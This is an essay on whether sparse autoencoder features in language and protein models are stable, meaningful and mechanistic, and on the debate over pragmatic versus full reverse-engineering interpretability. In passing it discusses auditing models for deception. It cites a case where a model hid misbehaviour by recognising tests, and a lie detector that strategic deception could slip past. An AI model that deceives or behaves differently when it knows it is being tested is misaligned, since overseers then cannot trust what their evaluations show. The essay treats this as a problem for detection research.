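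A practical alternative is to combine the relevant features into a single alarm, or use a probe, and measure how often it misses deception. The auditor then doesn't need to know which feature carries the concept in each case. This works for the kinds of deception in the test, but doesn't prepare the auditor for kinds that nobody thought to test.

Some researchers had hoped to eventually use SAEs to list everything a model represents and check the list for dangers, a plan known as enumerative safety. Marks doubts that such complete, accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than the vague, approximate kind. This is plausible when auditors want leads to investigate, since poorly labeled features can still provide them, but less so when they want evidence that a danger is absent. The one feature missing from a nearly complete list could be the one the model uses to deceive.

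## How much must be known for a scientific claim?

An auditor can use a feature with a rough label as long as the resulting alarm works. In a scientific claim the feature itself is the subject, so a researcher has to rule out other explanations of the same evidence. Which explanations matter depends on the claim:

| Claim | Rival explanations | Evidence that could exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists in the model | It is an accident of one SAE's training | Retrained SAEs; a model with random weights |
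| It represents a concept | It responds to a spelling, or to something that accompanies the concept | Near misses; the feature's effect on outputs |
| It is part of the model's mechanism for a task | Another mechanism produces the same outputs | Ablation; a match with the model's intermediate steps |
| It reveals something new about the world | The model is wrong, or the match is a coincidence | Independent data or a laboratory test |

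These claims need different kinds of depth. A biologist who uses a feature to guess what a protein does may not need to know how the model computes the feature. A claim about a mechanism in the model can be correct without revealing anything new about the world.

### Does the feature exist?

A neuron is computed by the network itself, but an SAE feature is a direction learned in one SAE training run, and a second run might learn a different one. If so, months of work on the first feature may reveal more about that SAE than about the model.

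Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how serious this problem is. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature was stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE:

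| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type also gave the least accurate reconstruction. For TopK SAEs, more training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens of training data.

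The unstable features seem to matter less than the stable ones. Even removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features' labels also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of the model's activation space. Many pairs of axes describe positions on a plane equally well, so two SAEs can recover the same plane with different axes. The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but any given feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, a researcher can defend a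 claim about the plane but not about a single direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

Their results are more reassuring than the earlier finding, also from GPT-2, that 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE. Results from one set of SAEs therefore don't reliably predict results from another, and anyone making a claim about a feature should check that feature.

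The size of the SAE matters too. Leask and others, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that features change with the size of the dictionary and concluded that they are not canonical units. For example, Templeton and colleagues' San Francisco feature became eleven features in a larger SAE. This undermines a claim that the model has exactly one San Francisco feature, but not a claim that it represents San Francisco.

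The amount of training data has a larger effect than the usual scores suggest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the features had a strict match. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

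Ghosh and colleagues give examples that show why a loose match isn't enough. One feature, active on comparative words often followed by "than", had nearly the same direction and label in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens and in the reference SAE. Another pair of features matched only moderately. The label from the SAE with less training data concerned cancer and other medical topics, while the label from the reference SAE concerned mathematical expressions, code and lists. A researcher with only the SAE trained on less data could have tested the medical label at length without discovering this difference. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit checks of reproducibility whenever scientists study single features.

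### Comparisons with random features

A more radical objection is that SAEs might score well without learning the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so claims about rare features need particular care.

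They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the parts at or near random values. These baselines scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a label | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the baseline that came closest overall was not very random, because each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a direction learned from the data. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. Freezing the decoder completely lowered one SAE's explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, and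 lowered the fact-editing score of another type of SAE from over 0.7 to about 0.6. The label test was also too easy because it used equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, because the results show that a good label score is weak evidence that a feature is real, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

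Reproducibility is a better test than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high label scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. A rough check of a single feature requires training only two more SAEs. By their definitions, an unstable feature has at most a 0.25% chance of reappearing in both, while a stable one has at least a 90% chance. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so this check is quick compared with months of study.

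A feature can pass the check without being a natural unit of the model, because SAEs with the same bias can make the same mistake every time, as they do with absorption.

### Does it represent the concept?

Near misses and newly written texts can show whether a feature responds to a concept or to something that accompanies it. The model's weights offer another kind of evidence. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from the weights without running any text through the model. They compare the feature's encoder and decoder directions with the model's own weights in four ways:

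- The encoder direction and the model's input vectors show which tokens tend to activate the feature.
- The decoder direction and the output weights show which tokens the feature promotes.
- The decoder direction and the next layer's query weights show whether the feature changes what a token "looks for" in the earlier text.
- The decoder direction and the next layer's key weights show whether the feature makes its token more likely to attract attention from later ones.

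Two features in Gemma-2-9B show how this can help with a label. One promotes "your" and "yours" along with their equivalents in Thai and Lithuanian. These are spelled very differently from the English words, which suggests the feature is about meaning. The other promotes "ex", "EX", "exh" and "eks", which suggests it is about spelling. With English examples alone, the two kinds of feature would be harder to distinguish.

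Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens and the ten tokens it promotes most have similar spellings and vectors. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models meet this definition. The exact share means little, because they set the cutoffs at the median values for one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers contain many features tied to particular input tokens, and the late layers contain many that promote particular output tokens.

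They tested these readings by ablation. For each semantic feature, they chose a non-semantic one with a decoder direction of similar size that was active on the same token. Removing the semantic feature affected the predicted token more in 88% to 100% of the pairs. They also found features that strongly influence the next layer's attention. Some of these may have no recognisable topic, so a label based on top examples would not describe what they do.

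Weights therefore provide evidence about effects that activations alone can't. But the method is a limited test of concepts. A feature that promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai" might fail the spelling test even though its meaning is clear. The ablations used each feature's most strongly activating text, so they provide little evidence about weak responses. The attention measures cover only the next layer, which is far from a complete mechanism.

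### Is it the model's mechanism?

Mechanisms are harder to establish because different computations can produce the same answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two groups of researchers who studied how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but a third group pointed out that the proposed mechanisms contradicted each other.

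This is the second paper in a series called *The Strange Science of Mechanistic Interpretability*. The first, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs.

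Suppose a network determines whether a number is divisible by 9. It might divide by 9 and check the remainder, or it might add up the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 9. Both methods always give the right answer, but for 585, only the second produces 18 as an intermediate result. A researcher could look for that sum in the network's activations and change it to see whether the answer changes.

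Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a single ideal explanation of this kind, so two contradictory mechanisms can't both be faithful to the model. In practice an explanation leaves things out, and "closely match" allows for different degrees of accuracy, so a researcher still needs a way to choose between a short approximate explanation and a long accurate one.

Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a chain of causes and make predictions that could be false. Among explanations that meet these requirements, they prefer those with more "virtues", meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include fitting the known data, predicting new data, being simple and accounting for many observations with the same parts.

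Completeness and minimality can conflict. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the whole model when researchers ablate the same parts of both, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. The whole network is complete, but it doesn't work as an explanation of itself. Removing minor parts makes a circuit easier to understand but may also remove something that matters on unusual inputs.

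### Description length

One way to weigh simplicity against accuracy is to measure both in bits. The total description length is

total = bits needed to state the explanation + bits needed to correct its errors

The second term is −log₂ P(data | explanation), which is small when the explanation makes the data likely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a closely related formula to define an explanation as "hard to vary" if no small change to it improves its balance of accuracy and simplicity.

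The feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", except "state", shows how this works. Suppose a researcher tests it on 1,000 such words. Adding an exception to the label costs about 20 bits, enough to pick out one word from a million. Without the exception, the researcher has to record each place where the label was wrong:

| Times the exceptional word occurs | Bits to record the errors one by one | Bits to add the exception to the label |
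|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 |
| 100 | 464 | 20 |

An exception is worth adding to a feature's label if it occurs three times, but not if it occurs only once. The best label therefore gets longer as the data grows, because patterns that looked like noise recur often enough to be worth describing. This means a label can be complete only for a certain amount and kind of text.

Using description length still requires judgement. The length needed to state a concept depends on what the reader already knows, so "glycosyltransferase" is a shorter label for a biochemist than for most other people. The formula also weights every error equally, but an auditor may accept a much longer description to cover a rare exception if it concerns deception.

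The same idea can guide the design of SAEs. Ordinary SAE training rewards using few active features, which encourages larger dictionaries with narrower features. But identifying each active feature takes more bits in a larger dictionary. If all features are equally common, identifying ten out of 4,096 takes 120 bits, while identifying five out of 34 million takes about 125, so halving the number of active features saves no bits in this case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimizing description length instead of the number of active features helps to avoid unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose dictionary size.

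For small models, a stricter test is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof that the model achieves at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof and a guarantee close to the model's real accuracy. Checking every input gives a tight guarantee, but it takes a lot of computation and explains little. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

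### Does it reveal something new about the world?

A feature may also be a clue about the subject a model has learned, in which case the evidence has to come from outside the model. *InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs on models of protein sequences and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. Several features were active at different places within the binding site of kinase enzymes. It checked these places against known parts of the site in one well-studied kinase, protein kinase A.

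Another group of features matched none of the Swiss-Prot concepts in the comparison. The researchers identified it as a glycosyltransferase group. Glycosyltransferases are enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, and amsK, the protein that most strongly activated one of these features, is a glycosyltransferase.

This supports the claim that the model represents a family of enzymes missing from the labels. Biologists already knew of the family, so it isn't yet a discovery about biology. A discovery might begin with a protein of unknown function that strongly activates the same features. A laboratory test could then show whether the protein attaches sugars.

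Models with random weights helped rule out the possibility that features match biological concepts without any learning. None of these models' features matched the concepts in Swiss-Prot, but hundreds were strongly associated with individual amino acids. A match with a single amino acid, like many of those found in Boltz-1, is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned any biology.

Coincidental matches are more likely when researchers compare many features with many labels. *RumiFold* (2026), which trained a language model to fold proteins, compared an SAE's 16,384 features with 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts, or about 152 million possible pairs. It could label 13.7% of the active features, versus 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. If chance matches were equally common in both, about one in 12 of the trained SAE's labels would be a coincidence.

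Even a correct match doesn't show that the concept originated in RumiFold, because it may already be present in the protein representations that RumiFold receives as input. When the researchers applied the same method to those representations, they could label 21.3% of the features. They also caution that they did not ablate or add any features, so the labels don't show what the features do.

Incomplete databases can also lower the score of an accurate feature. The *RumiFold* comparison counts a missing annotation as evidence that the concept is absent, so a feature scores lower when it correctly recognises an unannotated binding site, even though those activations may be the ones a biologist should investigate.

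### How much understanding is worth seeking?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for such detailed explanations at all. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now recommend choosing a task that tracks progress towards safe AI, trying the simplest methods first, and turning to new or more complex methods only when those fail.

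Their best argument comes from their own work on improving SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They measured progress using scores for reconstruction and sparsity. Lower reconstruction error was clearly better, but they couldn't tell how useful an SAE with a given error would be. They learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with probes for detecting harmful requests. They also cite work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers who only partly understood the model used simple steering to help reveal misbehaviour that had stayed hidden because the model recognised tests.

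Google DeepMind allows for curiosity-driven research. A task can be to test a prediction made from a hypothesis, and exploratory work can come first if it has a time limit. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody was looking for, and describes full reverse engineering as "one bet among several". It wants research to produce benefits within about ten years, so a slow approach is less attractive to it than to someone with more time.

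In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that when research is judged by tasks, understanding tends to be displaced as a goal. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but the results have to compete with methods that skip that work. Research that reveals how a model represents something may therefore end because it doesn't improve a score. yogesh mainly criticises combining understanding the model with improving the score, and thinks researchers should commit to one or the other.

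The argument for full reverse engineering is that understanding may prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. The glycosyltransferase features, for example, would have counted as failures in a task scored only by matches with the chosen Swiss-Prot concepts. General principles could be even more useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming species of beetle without learning how they evolved, and hope for laws that apply across many networks. Such a law might help with a future model for which nobody has yet designed a good test.

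Good performance on a task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind give the example of a lie detector that could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, because it recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". They recommend looking for such gaps and changing the task when it no longer matches the real goal. Someone who favours deeper interpretation could reply that finding these gaps may require knowing what the detector responds to.

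Both sides can accept a successful prediction as a sign of understanding, but they disagree about how long a project should continue without one. The pragmatists would have reason to change their view if researchers used a detailed mechanism to predict a failure that probes, steering and ordinary tests had missed, especially if the same explanation then worked on other models. More accurate reconstruction of activations by an SAE would not be enough.

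Supporters of full reverse engineering should become less confident if detailed explanations keep failing to predict anything that simpler methods don't, or if the units those explanations are built from still change from one SAE to the next. The argument for it as safety research would also weaken if simple methods continued to work on new models and new kinds of deception. The scientific reason to find out how the models work would remain.
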